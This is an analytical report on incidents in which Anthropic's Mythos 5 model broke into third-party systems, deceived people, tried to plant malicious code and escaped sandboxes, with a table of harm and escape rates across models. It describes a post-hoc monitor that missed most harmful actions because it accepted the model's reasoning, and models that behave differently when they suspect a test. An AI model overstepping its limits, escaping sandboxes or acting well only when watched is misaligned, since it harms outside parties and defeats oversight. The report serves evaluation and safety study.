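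Anthropic replaced an explanation that put much of the blame on a partner's mistake with one that blamed its own training. Anthropic says in its documentation for Mythos 5.1 that it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Outsiders are unlikely to see a much clearer example of a company not being defensive. But Anthropic had reasons to be thorough, because METR was going to investigate the same transcripts for at least eight weeks and could have reached the harsher conclusion first.

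*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and the September assessment describe stricter isolation of Anthropic's test environments, new requirements for partners, and more thorough monitoring. These changes should prevent another accident of this kind whatever the model is like. Anthropic also expanded the training meant to make its models behave well and tried to remove training tasks that reward cheating. It added to its release checks a faulty hacking test with no legitimate solution, because the earlier checks had given no warning of behavior this serious.

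The assessment also revealed a flaw in one of the monitors. A system that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning, the system flagged about half. The same reasoning had led the model to continue, so the monitor added very little protection in this case.

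The UK AI Security Institute also had to fix its testing. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the tests where the model tried to plant malicious code in a real project. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. That month, according to Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Anthropic called its model's behavior in the test severe, although the institute had provided the internet access.

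### Did the newer models improve?

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see how other models would behave. In one, a model could complete a hacking task only by going beyond the task's stated limits. Researchers counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Researchers also used ordinary software tasks to measure how often models tried to get out of a sandbox, the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in.

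| Model | Severe harm in the hacking task | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox tasks suggested that the problem was solved in Mythos 5.1, but in the hacking task the model still did something severely harmful in a third of runs. That was far better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.7, one of the models involved in the real break-ins. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact ranking, because an AI system ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behavior. Even so, either set of results alone would give the wrong idea of Mythos 5.1.

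Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the next model, Mythos 5.2, used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. The rate for Opus 5.5 was 3.3 percent.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models did. How good this result looks depends on whether one is more concerned about models leaving the sandbox or about what they do outside it. Simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules, reduced how often models reached outside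 by up to 96 percent. Because these measures change the conditions the model works in, they protect only the users who adopt them.

### Better after the incidents, or because of them?

Mythos 5.2 came out in November, after the incidents and the repairs, and behaved better than Mythos 5. The order of events doesn't show that the repairs caused the improvement. The retest of the face-analysis companies couldn't establish the cause from the order of events either.

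Mythos 5 was an unusually bad model in these tests. If a company compares its worst model with the next one, the next one will usually look better even if nobody changes anything on purpose. Sandbox escapes had also been falling across most models before Mythos 5. Anthropic says that biased reasoning had been declining too, although the company wasn't closely tracking it, and attributes the decline to training changes made for other reasons. Its researchers searched the training data and could not find a single root cause for what Mythos 5 did, which makes it harder to be sure that they have removed the cause.

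The best evidence for a general repair is that when Anthropic added more training tasks that teach good behavior, models showed less biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. This is closer to an experiment than comparing one release with the next, because the researchers chose what to change. It suggests that the added training helps, but it doesn't show how much of the fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent the training explains. To find out, Anthropic could train otherwise identical models with and without each repair. That would be very expensive for a model the size of Mythos, but tests on smaller models might show which repairs mattered most.

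### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness makes the improvement harder to interpret. Pogorelec reports that, compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

Suppose a model goes through 100 sandbox scenarios and reaches outside the sandbox in 3 of them. It suspects a test in 80 scenarios and behaves perfectly in those, so all 3 failures come from the 20 it thinks are real. The published failure rate is 3 percent, but the rate that matters is the 15 percent for scenarios the model thinks are real. A newer model that differs only in suspecting tests more often will score better without being any safer for users.

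Tests can also overstate harmful behavior, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do to real people. In Anthropic's hacking simulation, whenever Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5 did something severely harmful, it had correctly said that the environment was fake. Their rates of about 30 percent might therefore overstate how often they would do such things in the real world.

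Models are not good at telling tests from real situations. During a real incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it was breaking into a company's database. It may not have fully believed this. It was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outsider would see its answer, and researchers who examined its internal activity found weak signs that it was less certain than it sounded. How often a model mentions being tested is therefore an unreliable guide to what it believes, and a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one.

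Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing models on situations that really happened. Anthropic took the transcripts of the break-ins, stopped them just before a harmful step and had other models decide what to do next. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its attack, Mythos 5.1 declined to go ahead about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 23 percent for Mythos 5 itself. Opus 5 always declined at that point, but almost never declined in the internal research model's transcript. The method is limited because each model was continuing work it hadn't done itself and chose only one step. But the transcripts contain evidence from the real internet, which a simulation can only imitate. METR could run the same replays on Mythos 5.2 with transcripts that Anthropic hasn't used.
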